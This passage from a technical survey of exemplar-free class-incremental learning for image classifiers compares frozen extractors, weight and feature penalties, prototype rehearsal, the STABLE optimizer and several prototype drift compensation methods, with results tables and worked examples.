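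Freezing the feature extractor is a strong baseline when the first task is large. Yu and colleagues trained a network on half the classes, froze it, and added the rest in ten further tasks. Its final accuracy was 46.3% on CIFAR-100 and 50.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Even with a correction for prototype drift, none of the exemplar-free methods they tested did better on CIFAR-100, and the best was only one point ahead on the ImageNet subset. iCaRL, which stores old images, did not beat the frozen network either.

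Freezing has an advantage in overall accuracy in this setting because the extractor trained on half of the test classes. But Yu and colleagues found that a network that kept training under a weight penalty was more accurate than the frozen one on every task except the first.

### Adapting a pre-trained extractor once

A pre-trained extractor depends less on the first task, because it has already learned from many other classes. It may still fit the new images poorly, for example if it trained on photographs and now must classify drawings. Panos, Kobe and colleagues (2023), in *First Session Adaptation*, adapt such an extractor during the first task and then freeze it. They argue that the first adjustment to a new kind of image matters most, and that the ideal features change less from one later task to the next.

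The method attaches a temporary linear head and trains with cross-entropy on the first task. It then discards the head and classifies with linear discriminant analysis, as SLDA does. Training can change the whole extractor or only its FiLM parameters, which are a learned scale and shift for each channel of a convolutional layer. Changing the whole extractor worked better with many images per class, and FiLM worked better with few.

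Panos and colleagues gave every method the same pre-trained network, and their own method significantly improved on the best existing results in 15 of 16 settings. They concluded that methods that keep adapting the extractor were not working as expected, because the extra training seemed to do more harm through forgetting than good through better features.

McDonnell and colleagues measured how much adaptation on the first of ten tasks helps an NCM head. The table compares final accuracy, in per cent, with that of a network fine-tuned on all classes together.

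| Dataset | NCM, extractor unchanged | NCM, adapted on first task | Fine-tuned on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 70.1 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| CUB-200 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 90.5 |
| Cars | 37.7 | 40.5 | 86.9 |

Adaptation adds nearly nine points on ImageNet-R, whose paintings and cartoons differ from ordinary photographs, but almost nothing on ImageNet-A or the bird dataset CUB-200. RanPAC, which adds a stronger head, comes within two points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200. It is eight to ten points behind on the other three datasets, so better features would probably help there.

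Adapting to the first task can also make later ones harder. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues with six tasks of bird species, training a pre-trained network on the first task raised accuracy on those birds from 78.5% to 84.1%. After all six tasks, however, the adapted network's accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 52.1% for the unchanged one. On flowers, adaptation raised final accuracy from 73.6% to 76.9%.

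Some recent methods skip adaptation. *TAP*, from November 2026, keeps CLIP's image and text encoders frozen and tries to use their features more fully. It accumulates statistics for each class and combines them with text descriptions, using the current images to learn how much weight to give each description template.

### Are features learned in sequence any better?

Freezing makes sense if further training would not have produced better features. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, tested this with features that involve no learning at all. Their method, RanDumb, multiplies an image's pixels by fixed random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ and takes the cosine and sine of each result:

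$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\big[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\,\sin(\omega_1^\top x),\,\dots,\,\cos(\omega_D^\top x),\,\sin(\omega_D^\top x)\big].$$

The inner product of two images' feature vectors is close to one if the images are nearly identical and close to zero if they are very different. RanDumb then classifies the vectors using class means and a covariance shared across classes.

In the online setting, with one class at a time and a single pass over the data, RanDumb reached 28.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best competing method reached 26.5%, and a network trained for one pass on all classes together reached 33.0%. On CIFAR-10, RanDumb reached 55.6%, below the best competing method's 58.9%.

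The head accounts for much of this result. Without the covariance, RanDumb's accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 12.0%. If the covariance is kept and raw pixels replace the random features, accuracy is 19.0%, still higher than several methods that train a deep network and store 500 images. Many of the comparisons therefore change the head as well as the features.

Prabhu and colleagues limit their conclusion to online learning with few or no exemplars. With many passes over each task, the best method in Xu and Krawczyk's tests reached 46.9% on ten-task CIFAR-100, far above RanDumb. However, Jučas and Pan's random network reached 45.3% with a shared-covariance head after 20 tasks, while the best method in Xu and Krawczyk's 20-task test reached 35.5%. The two papers may differ in other ways, but this suggests that training the extractor from scratch on very small tasks can be worse than leaving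 it untrained.

Prabhu and colleagues also tested a frozen vision transformer on sequences that start with two classes and add one per task. They compared it with SLCA, which keeps fine-tuning the transformer at a low learning rate. Both reached 86.8% on CIFAR-100, but the frozen network scored 64.9% against SLCA's 54.2% on ImageNet-R, and 67.1% against 18.2% on Cars. Fine-tuning does especially poorly when tasks are this small. McDonnell and colleagues list SLCA at 67.7% on Cars with ten tasks, so most of its deficit on that dataset probably comes from the way the classes were split. The split does not affect a classifier with a fixed extractor and a head built from sums.

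*Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (Elkhayat, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) shows that good frozen features are not enough for an NCM head. The paper compares NCM with a trained head on each of two frozen networks pre-trained on skin images, Google's Derm model and PanDerm. The trained head has a separate small neural network for every task and picks the class with the highest probability across all of them.

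On HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions, the trained head reached 92.3% with PanDerm and 89.3% with the Derm model. NCM reached 58.0% and 64.8%, below iCaRL's 73.3% with 100 stored images per class. These are averages of per-class accuracy, so common diseases do not dominate. The features contained information that distances to class means did not use. When Elkhayat and colleagues added a learned projection into a curved space before classifying by the nearest mean, accuracy rose to around 80% with either network.

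Elkhayat and colleagues report exactly zero forgetting for both heads. Freezing keeps an old class's scores from changing, but new classes still compete with it, so accuracy on old tasks would normally decline a little. The zero may mean that they compared only classes within the same task, which would be easier than class-incremental learning.

### Penalising change during training

A method can also keep training the extractor but add a penalty for moving away from its previous state. The total loss is then the loss on the new task plus $\gamma$ times the penalty. A larger $\gamma$ reduces forgetting but also limits how much the extractor learns from the new task.

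Feature distillation penalises changes in the features themselves. It keeps a copy of the extractor from the end of the previous task, passes each new image through both versions, and measures the distance between the results:

$$L_{\text{distill}}=\lVert f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)\rVert .$$

Since no old images are available, the penalty applies only to images of new classes. Features of old images can still drift if those images look very different from the new ones.

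Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes in the network's parameters, and does so more strongly for parameters that mattered to earlier tasks:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}=\sum_p \tfrac12\,\mathcal F_p\,(\theta_p-\theta_p^{\,t-1})^2 .$$

The importance $\mathcal F_p$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to parameter $p$. If two parameters both move by 0.2 and have importances of 10 and 0.1, their penalties are 0.2 and 0.002. Memory aware synapses (MAS) uses a penalty of the same form but measures importance by how sensitive the squared length of the output vector is to each parameter.

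Yu and colleagues applied all three penalties to networks trained with the triplet loss, using NCM as the classifier. The table shows final accuracy in per cent without correcting old prototypes. The networks for birds and flowers were pre-trained, while the other two started from random weights and learned half the classes in the first task.

| Training after the first task | Birds, 6 tasks | Flowers, 6 tasks | CIFAR-100, 11 tasks | ImageNet subset, 11 tasks |
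|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 50.3 | 76.9 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| No penalty | 37.4 | 29.1 | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| Feature distillation | 51.4 | 63.5 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| EWC | 54.2 | 79.6 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| MAS | 51.9 | 70.9 | 43.1 | 50.8 |

Every penalty beats unrestrained training on every dataset, but none beats freezing on all four. EWC is the best choice for birds and flowers but the worst of the three penalties on the other two datasets. Yu and colleagues point out that EWC and MAS restrain the features only through the weights, while distillation acts on the features directly and leaves less drift. That fits the CIFAR-100 results but not the flower results, where distillation scores 16 points lower than EWC.

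A penalty that works for a few tasks can fail over many. Li and colleagues added EWC to the LoRA network that had collapsed under Adam, and trained it with Adam again. Final accuracy on ImageNet-R was 60.0% with ten tasks. With a hundred tasks it was 0.6%, no better than without the penalty.

### Rehearsing stored prototypes

Penalties limit change, but they don't give the network anything from the old classes to compare new classes with. Prototype rehearsal does, without storing images. It generates artificial features around each stored prototype and trains the output layer on both these and the features of new images. These methods therefore classify with a learned linear head instead of nearest class mean (NCM).

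The artificial features never pass through the extractor, so they cannot constrain it directly. They can still influence it through the output layer, which keeps a region of feature space for each old class. A new image whose features fall in one of these regions has a high loss, and the gradient of that loss changes the extractor so that the image's features move out of the region.

PASS, an early method of this kind from 2021, adds Gaussian noise to the stored class means. In Xu and Krawczyk's tests, its final accuracy on ten-task CIFAR-100 was 30.8%, slightly below the 31.9% of Learning without Forgetting, which stores no prototypes. Xu and Krawczyk argue that Gaussian samples cluster near the class mean, where classification is already easy, and that drift makes the mean unreliable. Raising the number of Gaussian samples per batch from 64 to 256 lowered final accuracy on 20-task TinyImageNet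 from 28.4% to 27.2%.

Their own method, from June 2026, places samples closer to the boundaries between classes. For each sample $p$ drawn from an old class, it finds the nearest feature vector $e$ of a different class in the batch and creates a point between them:

$$\tilde x=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)e,\qquad \tfrac12<\alpha<1 .$$

The new point gets the label of the old class. With $p$ at (3, 1), $e$ at (1, 2) and $\alpha=0.7$, it lies at (2.4, 1.3), 30% of the way from $p$ to $e$. Xu and Krawczyk derive the lower limit on $\alpha$ from Mahalanobis distance, but for points on the straight line between $p$ and $e$ the limit is ½ whatever the covariance. Setting $\alpha$ above ½ keeps the point closer to $p$ than to the one image at $e$, but the point may still be on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes.

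The second part of the method weights the classes in the loss. Each class has a virtual example count, which starts at 100 and grows to at most 500 as the class ages, and its weight is roughly one divided by that count. A class with a count of 300 has about a third the weight of one that has just arrived. This seems an odd way to counter a bias toward recent classes, because the oldest get the least weight. Xu and Krawczyk reason that prototypes are most useful soon after they are made and should count for less as they age.

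The new method builds on Elastic Feature Consolidation, which limits how far the features move and also updates the prototypes. These are the final accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained from scratch.

| Sequence | PASS | Elastic Feature Consolidation | With boundary samples and class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 30.8 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 17.6 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
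| TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 24.5 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 tasks | 18.5 | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | 7.2 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 26.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 |

The additions gain 1.3 to 3.4 points, much less than the gap between PASS and Elastic Feature Consolidation, so most of the improvement since 2021 came before the new sampling rule. On TinyImageNet with 20 tasks, boundary samples alone raised accuracy from 28.4% to 30.4%, and class weights alone to 30.9%. Using several neighbours per prototype instead of one made the results worse.

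Stored prototypes also stayed closer to the true class means on TinyImageNet, although Xu and Krawczyk did not design the method to reduce drift. They acknowledge that the method still needs reasonably accurate prototypes and informative neighbours from other classes.

### The STABLE optimizer

EWC and feature distillation use a penalty strength chosen before training. Li and colleagues argue that the right strength changes during a task, because the parameters move fastest just after a new task begins. Their optimizer, STABLE, adjusts the strength at every step to keep the trained parameters $\theta$ near their values at the end of the previous task, $\theta_t^\star$:

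$$\min_\theta L_{t+1}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_t^\star\rVert\le\tau .$$

STABLE sets the drift budget, a distance $\tau$, during the first task, when there are no earlier tasks to protect and training is unrestricted. Near the end of that task, it records the squared length of each parameter update, sums these over every five consecutive steps, and multiplies the 75th percentile of the sums by 20 to get $\tau^2$. Squared lengths add when steps point in unrelated directions, so $\tau$ is roughly how far 100 fairly large steps in random directions would move the parameters.

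From the second task on, each training step begins by adding a pullback term to the gradient of the new task's loss:

$$\tilde g=\nabla L_{t+1}(\theta)+2\lambda(\theta-\theta_t^\star).$$

The pull toward the old parameters grows with the distance from them and with the multiplier $\lambda$. Adam then takes its usual step using $\tilde g$.

After the step, STABLE measures the new distance $\rho=\lVert\theta-\theta_t^\star\rVert$ and updates the multiplier:

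$$\lambda\leftarrow\begin{cases}\lambda+\eta\,(\rho^2-\tau_+^2+\bar r) & \text{if }\rho>\tau_+,\\[2pt] \lambda\,(\rho^2/\tau_-^2)^{\eta} & \text{if }\rho<\tau_-,\\[2pt] \lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The limits $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ are 5% above and below the budget, which prevents constant small corrections. The step size $\eta$ is 0.03. The term $\bar r$ is the average amount by which $\rho^2$ has exceeded $\tau^2$ so far in the task, so repeated violations make the multiplier rise faster.

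If the budget is 0.2 and the parameters have moved by 0.4, with $\bar r=0.05$, the multiplier rises by 0.03 × (0.16 − 0.044 + 0.05), or about 0.005 per step. If the distance later falls to 0.1, the multiplier shrinks by 3.8% per step and halves in about 18 steps. Because of this fast decay, the model can learn more freely once the parameters are back within the budget.

The limit is soft, so the parameters can exceed it for a while. In the 100-task ImageNet-R run, the distance rose sharply after each task change that Li and colleagues examined, then fell as the multiplier increased. With ordinary Adam, the distance levelled off at 5 to 16 times the budget.

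The table gives final accuracies in per cent. All the incremental methods use a whitened NCM head, and the last column gives the accuracy of the same LoRA network trained on all classes together.

| Sequence | LoRA with Adam | LoRA with STABLE | Best specialised method | All classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | 0.66 | 73.12 | 72.54 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | 1.30 | 88.77 | 87.72 | 92.32 |
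| ImageNet-A-100, 50 tasks | 1.25 | 62.34 | 61.69 | 72.68 |

STABLE prevents the collapse on all three sequences. It beats the best specialised method by only about one point or less, but it trains 0.44 million parameters, while InfLoRA, the runner-up on two of the sequences, trains 18 to 37 million. The comparison with Adam is not perfectly controlled, because the STABLE runs on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A-100 used batches of 24 images and the Adam runs used 128. The difference in batch size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points or more.

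Li and colleagues tested whether the changing multiplier matters by replacing it with a constant. On ImageNet-A-100, the best of six constants reached 56.38%, compared with 62.34% for STABLE. A constant ten times smaller reached 36.12%, and one ten times larger reached 52.18%. The best constant for ImageNet-A-100 reached only 38.84% on ImageNet-R, where STABLE reached 73.12%. The ImageNet-R comparison is less fair because they did not tune the constant for that dataset, but STABLE sets its budget without such tuning. They also tried a fixed budget, moving the parameters back to its edge whenever the parameters crossed it. This reached at most 54.61% on ImageNet-A-100, also below STABLE.

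The budget applies to each task separately, so small movements could add up over a long sequence. In a 100-task run with a budget of 0.203, Li and colleagues found that the parameters ended each task they examined 0.08 to 0.10 away from where they had started it. If all 99 later tasks moved them that far in the same direction, the total would be about 40 to 50 times the budget. But forgetting grew more slowly as the run went on. It was 4.2 points after ten tasks, 8.6 after fifty and 9.9 after a hundred, and the oldest third of the tasks had lost slightly less than the middle third.

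Li and colleagues did not test a frozen extractor, so it is harder to tell how much STABLE gains over freezing. Results from other papers give a rough idea, because a head built from sums on fixed features scores about the same however many tasks the data is split into. Prabhu and colleagues' frozen transformer reached 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and 64.9% on ImageNet-R. McDonnell and colleagues added random features and a ridge head to a frozen transformer and reached 89.0% and 71.8%. STABLE is well ahead of Prabhu and colleagues' result on ImageNet-R but almost level with McDonnell and colleagues' results on both datasets. The pre-trained weights and test images may differ between papers, so only a direct comparison could show how much the extra training improves accuracy.

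Li and colleagues tested STABLE only with small sets of added parameters (LoRA or prompts) in pre-trained vision transformers and CLIP. They leave full fine-tuning and training from scratch, where features usually change the most, to future work, so it is not yet known whether a drift budget would work there.

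## Estimating how far old prototypes have moved

A method can also let the feature extractor change and then move the old prototypes to match, which is called drift compensation. An exemplar-free method cannot compute the true shift of an old class mean, $\Delta_c$, but it does have the current task's images. At the end of task $t$, it can pass each image $x_i$ through the new extractor $f_t$ and a saved copy of the previous one, $f_{t-1}$, and see how far that image's features have moved:

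$$\delta_i=f_t(x_i)-f_{t-1}(x_i).$$

The method then uses these shifts to estimate how far the old class means have moved. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk treat the main methods as one family, each applying a map $A_t$ to the stored prototypes. The map either adds an estimated shift, $A_t(z)=z+\hat\Delta$, or is a function fitted to the current images.

All of these methods assume that if old and current images have similar features before the network learns the new classes, those features will move in similar ways during training. This is only approximately true, because two images with the same features before training can have different features afterward.

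### Averaging the shifts of nearby images

Semantic Drift Compensation (SDC), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates the shift of an old prototype as a weighted average of the current images' shifts:

$$\hat\Delta_c=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert f_{t-1}(x_i)-\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1}$ is the stored prototype, including any earlier corrections. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly an image's influence falls with distance. An image at distance $\sigma$ from the prototype has weight 0.61, and one at $3\sigma$ has weight 0.011. SDC adds $\hat\Delta_c$ to the prototype and repeats the calculation after every task. Yu and colleagues scaled all features to length one and set $\sigma$ to 0.3, or 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

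They added the correction to the bird and flower networks from the previous section. These are the final accuracies in per cent.

| Training after the first task | Birds, old prototypes | Birds, SDC | Flowers, old prototypes | Flowers, SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.4 | 49.3 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| Feature distillation | 51.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| EWC | 54.2 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| MAS | 51.9 | 54.4 | 70.9 | 76.0 |

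SDC raised final accuracy in every case. On birds (CUB-200), the network without a penalty gained the most, as it had the most drift to correct. It still finished slightly below a frozen extractor on birds (49.3% against 50.3%) and far below one on flowers (35.3% against 76.9%). EWC with SDC beat the frozen extractor by 6.1 points on birds and 7.0 on flowers, so in these tests correction worked best when combined with a limit on drift.

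Yu and colleagues also used the old bird images to measure how far the prototypes were from the real class means. SDC reduced the average distance but did not eliminate it.

### A rotation that averaging cannot follow

SDC estimates a prototype's shift exactly if all the features near it move by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose instead that training rotates the feature space by 90 degrees about the origin, which moves each point $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$. The features of two current images start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an old prototype is at (4, 0). The image features move to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), shifts of (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The old class mean moves to (0, 4), a shift of (−4, 4).

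With $\sigma=1$, the squared distances from the prototype to the images are 9 and 17, and the weights are

$$w_1=e^{-4.5}=0.01111,\qquad w_2=e^{-8.5}=0.00020 .$$

After normalisation, they are 0.982 and 0.018. The estimated shift is therefore

$$0.982\,(-1,1)+0.018\,(-1,-1)=(-1,\;0.96),$$

which puts the prototype at about (3.0, 0.96). It is now 4.27 from the true mean, compared with 5.66 before the correction.

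Changing the kernel width does not help much. A very narrow kernel uses only the shift of the nearest image and puts the estimated prototype at (3, 1), while a very wide one averages both shifts equally and puts it at (3, 0). A weighted average of shifts cannot be longer than the longest of them, which here is 1.41, but the old class moved by 5.66.

A linear map fits both images exactly:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

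The map moves the prototype to the right place even though both images were far from it. It works at that distance because the same linear rule applies everywhere, which may not be true of a real network.

### Fitting a map from old features to new

Gomez-Villa and colleagues use this idea in Learnable Drift Compensation (LDC). After each task, they keep both extractors fixed and fit a map $A_t$ that predicts the new features of the current images from their old ones:

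$$\min_{A_t}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert A_t f_{t-1}(x_i)-f_t(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Each old prototype then moves to $A_t\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1}$. The fit needs no class labels, so LDC also works with extractors trained on unlabelled images. Gomez-Villa and colleagues train the map by gradient descent for 20 passes over the current data. Least squares would also give a direct solution,

$$A_t=\Big(\sum_i f_t(x_i)f_{t-1}(x_i)^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i f_{t-1}(x_i)f_{t-1}(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

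provided the second matrix has an inverse. In the rotation example that matrix is the identity, and the formula gives the rotation directly.

Their main ablation compares kinds of map on ten-task CIFAR-100. The figures are final accuracies in per cent. Learning without Forgetting was used for training with labels and CaSSLe for training without them, though the CaSSLe prototypes came from the 25% of images that had labels.

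| Map | Trained with labels | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.4 | 35.0 |
| Linear with a bias | 45.2 | 34.3 |
| Linear followed by ReLU | 41.2 | 29.1 |
| Two-layer network | 43.7 | 34.9 |

The simplest map, a linear one, did best, although its lead over the two-layer network is smaller than the variation between runs with labels. One possible reason is that a linear map sends the mean of a class's features to the mean of the mapped features, which a non-linear map generally doesn't do. For example, squaring 0 and 2 gives 0 and 4, whose mean is 2, but squaring the mean of 0 and 2 gives 1. A non-linear map could therefore misplace a prototype even if it mapped each image's features perfectly.

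Without any correction, the network trained with labels scored 40.5%, so LDC added about 5 points. The gain was similar on TinyImageNet, from 28.6% to 34.2%, and larger on ImageNet-100, from 44.0% to 51.4%. On the first two datasets, LDC was about as accurate as recomputing each prototype from 20 stored images per class.

LDC also helped when a pre-trained vision transformer was finetuned on ten tasks of car models. It raised accuracy from 53.4% to 62.9%, using a two-layer network instead of a linear map.

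LDC's drift estimates can be biased when the current images don't represent the drift of old classes. Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge this, and their corrected prototypes are still less accurate than oracle prototypes.

### Moving current images closer to an old prototype

SDC estimates a prototype's shift from images near it, but there may be few of them. *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Goswami, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, 2024) presents Adversarial Drift Compensation (ADC), which alters current images until the old extractor gives them features close to that prototype. ADC borrows from adversarial attacks, which change an image so that a network misclassifies it.

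For each old class, ADC takes the 100 current images whose old features are closest to the prototype. It then changes their pixels in small steps that reduce the squared distance:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert},\qquad L=\lVert f_{t-1}(x)-\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

ADC alters the images in three steps, with a step size $\alpha$ of 25. It keeps only the altered images that an NCM head on the old extractor assigns to the old class. It passes these through the old and new extractors, averages the shifts in their features and adds the result to the prototype. It doesn't need distance weights because the images are already close to the prototype.

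In the rotation example, an altered image that reached (4, 0) under the old extractor would move to (0, 4) under the new one, so its shift would be exactly right. An image that reached only (3, 0) would shift by (−3, 3), which would put the prototype at (1, 3), still only 1.41 from the true mean.

This works only if the new extractor gives the altered images features similar to those of real old-class images. An altered picture of a lorry may have the features of a cat in the old extractor without looking like one, and its features in the new extractor may differ from a cat's. Goswami and colleagues found that images closer to the old prototype before training, including altered images, were also closer to the oracle prototype afterwards. They attribute this to the distillation in their training, which keeps the two extractors similar. The correction may therefore be less reliable for an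 extractor trained without such a constraint.

On ten-task CIFAR-100, the network scored 41.3% with uncorrected prototypes and 46.5% with ADC. The ablation varied one setting at a time:

- Using 25 images per old class gave 44.0%, 100 gave 46.5% and 500 gave 46.8%.
- A step size of 1 gave 44.9%, 25 gave 46.5% and 100 gave 45.3%.
- Taking ten steps instead of three lowered accuracy to 45.3%.

The alteration does not always succeed. After the last task, an average of 59 of the 100 images were assigned to the intended class. Using five steps raised this average to 69 without changing accuracy much. Because 59 is an average, some classes could still have very few usable images.

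ADC's gain was larger on fine-grained datasets, whose classes resemble one another and for which the network was pre-trained. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 58.0% on ten tasks of bird species, and from 31.6% to 45.1% on fourteen tasks of car models. The extra computation is about 3.1% of training on ten-task CIFAR-100, but it grows with the number of old classes. ADC also needs clear task boundaries and plenty of images from the current task, so Goswami and colleagues say it would need changes for online learning or tasks with only a few images.

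On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, the average cosine between ADC's estimated shifts and the true shifts was about 0.9 after the second task and fell to 0.7 later. For SDC on the same networks, the average started at about 0.15, and the cosine was negative for some classes.

How useful an estimate is depends on this cosine and on its length. If $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated and true shifts, the correction brings the prototype closer to the true mean only when

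$$\lVert\hat\Delta_c\rVert<2\cos\theta\,\lVert\Delta_c\rVert .$$

When the cosine between the estimated and true shifts is 0.15, an estimate longer than 30% of the true shift makes the prototype worse than leaving it uncorrected. At a cosine of 0.7, an estimate of exactly the right length still leaves an error of 77% of the original drift, and at 0.9 it leaves 45%.

### Restraining the directions that affect predictions

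Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, keep SDC's weighted average but also limit the drift that it has to estimate. Elastic Feature Consolidation (EFC) does both with one matrix, which measures how much the head's predictions change when the features move in each direction. For an image $x$ with features $f$, the matrix is

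$$E_x=\sum_y p_y\,\Big(\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial f}\Big)\Big(\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial f}\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of class $y$. Averaging $E_x$ over the images of task $t$ gives the empirical feature matrix $E_t$.

With two classes, the formula reduces to $p_1p_2(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the classes' output weights. If both probabilities are 0.5 and $w_1-w_2=(2,0)$, then

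$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first feature affects the prediction. With $K$ classes, the predictions depend on at most $K-1$ directions, so after a first task of ten classes, features can move in most directions of a 512-dimensional space without changing the predictions.

During the next task, EFC penalises the shift of each current image according to its direction:

$$L_{\text{EFM}}=\delta_i^\top(\lambda E_{t-1}+\eta I)\,\delta_i ,$$

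with $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.1$. In the two-class example, moving the first feature by 0.3 costs 0.909, while moving the second by the same amount costs 0.009. Ordinary feature distillation would charge the same for both. Magistri and colleagues checked the matrix by adding noise to the features. After three tasks, noise in the directions that the matrix marks as important lowered accuracy on all three tasks, and noise in the other directions had no effect.

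After training, EFC moves the prototypes with SDC's formula, but uses the matrix to measure distance:

$$w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(f_{t-1}(x_i)-\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1})^\top E_{t-1}(f_{t-1}(x_i)-\hat\mu_c^{\,t-1})}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

An image now has a high weight if the head would give it nearly the same predictions as the prototype. In the two-class example, an image that differs from the prototype by (0, 5) gets the full weight of 1. This could be a weakness, because the image may be far from the prototype in feature space and may have drifted differently. The method also still averages observed shifts, so it cannot follow the rotation in the earlier example.

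EFC uses the updated prototypes for rehearsal. The ablation on CIFAR-100 compares final accuracy, in per cent, with and without the prototype update.

| Sequence | No update | With update |
|---|---|---|
| Large first task, 10 steps | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Large first task, 20 steps | 52.6 | 55.8 |
| Equal tasks, 10 steps | 39.3 | 43.6 |
| Equal tasks, 20 steps | 27.3 | 32.2 |

The update helps more when all tasks are the same size, which is also when the extractor has to change more. In another ablation, replacing the directional penalty with feature distillation gave a result close to that of FeTrIL, which freezes the extractor, so distillation seems to have kept the extractor from learning much.

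### Retrieving shifts from unlabelled images

SDC's average can include images from outside the current task. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Rao, Ha and colleagues, 2026) adds 1,024 unlabelled ImageNet pictures to the current images and calls the combined set anchors. Its Hopfield-based Distribution Compensator (HopDC) passes each anchor through the old and new extractors and stores the anchor's old features, scaled to length one, along with its shift.

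For each old class, HopDC draws artificial features from a Gaussian with the stored mean and covariance. It scales each one to length one, giving a query $z$, and estimates its shift as

$$\hat\delta(z)=\sum_i p_i\,\delta_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{k_i^\top z/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{k_j^\top z/\tau}} ,$$

where $k_i$ is the scaled old feature vector of anchor $i$. The sums run over the 400 anchors most similar to $z$, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.05. HopDC adds the estimated shifts to the artificial features and computes a new class mean from the result, along with a new covariance.

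HopDC is named after Hopfield networks, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or noisy version of it. In the modern continuous version, one step of recall is the same calculation as attention in a transformer. HopDC uses that calculation to retrieve shifts without any training.

HopDC is closer to SDC than its name suggests. For vectors of length one, $k_i^\top z=1-\tfrac12\lVert k_i-z\rVert^2$, so

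$$p_i\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert k_i-z\rVert^2}{2\tau}\Big).$$

This is SDC's Gaussian weight with $\sigma=\sqrt\tau$. A temperature of 0.05 gives a kernel width of 0.22, which is between the two values Yu and colleagues used. HopDC adds extra anchors, keeps only the most similar ones, and uses many samples per class instead of the mean alone.

Rao and colleagues also prove an error bound. They assume that the true shift is a function $\delta(z)$ of the old features, and that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. Because the weights sum to one, the error is a weighted average of the differences between the anchors' shifts and the true one, which gives

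$$\lVert\hat\delta(z)-\delta(z)\rVert\;\le\;L\sum_i p_i\lVert k_i-z\rVert\;\le\;L\Big(\min_i\lVert k_i-z\rVert+\sqrt{2\tau\log N}\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of anchors in the average, so 400 with the default settings.

For the second inequality, let $a_i=\lVert k_i-z\rVert^2/2\tau$. The weighted average of the $a_i$ equals $-\log\sum_i e^{-a_i}$ plus the entropy of the weights. The first term is at most $\min_i a_i$ and the entropy is at most $\log N$. Multiplying by $2\tau$ bounds the average squared distance, and taking the square root gives the result. The paper's derivation omits the entropy, so one of its inequalities is reversed, but its final bound is correct.

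The first term is small if at least one anchor is similar to the old class. The second term comes from averaging over several anchors. With $\tau=0.05$ and $N=400$, it is 0.77, more than half the distance between two orthogonal unit vectors (1.41). The bound therefore allows a large error even when an anchor matches the query exactly, although the actual error may be much smaller.

Adding anchors reduces the first term only slowly. If the features vary in ten independent directions, halving the distance to the nearest anchor takes roughly a thousand times as many anchors. At a fixed temperature, averaging over more anchors also raises the second term. The constant $L$ depends on how the old classes actually moved, so an exemplar-free learner cannot compute the bound.

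Scaling the features also requires the shift to depend only on the scaled features, because vectors with the same direction but different lengths become the same query. In the rotation example, the prototype at (4, 0) becomes (1, 0), an exact match for the first image. HopDC would copy that image's shift and place the prototype at (3, 1), 4.24 from the true mean. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes the requirement is met. The problem may matter less for vision transformers, which usually end in a layer that keeps feature lengths similar.

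The main experiment applies HopDC to a pre-trained vision transformer after several kinds of training. The head uses a mean and a regularised covariance for each class. These are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over birds, cars, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, each split into ten tasks.

| Training | No correction | HopDC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 66.6 | 78.8 |
| Finetuning with distillation | 80.9 | 85.2 |
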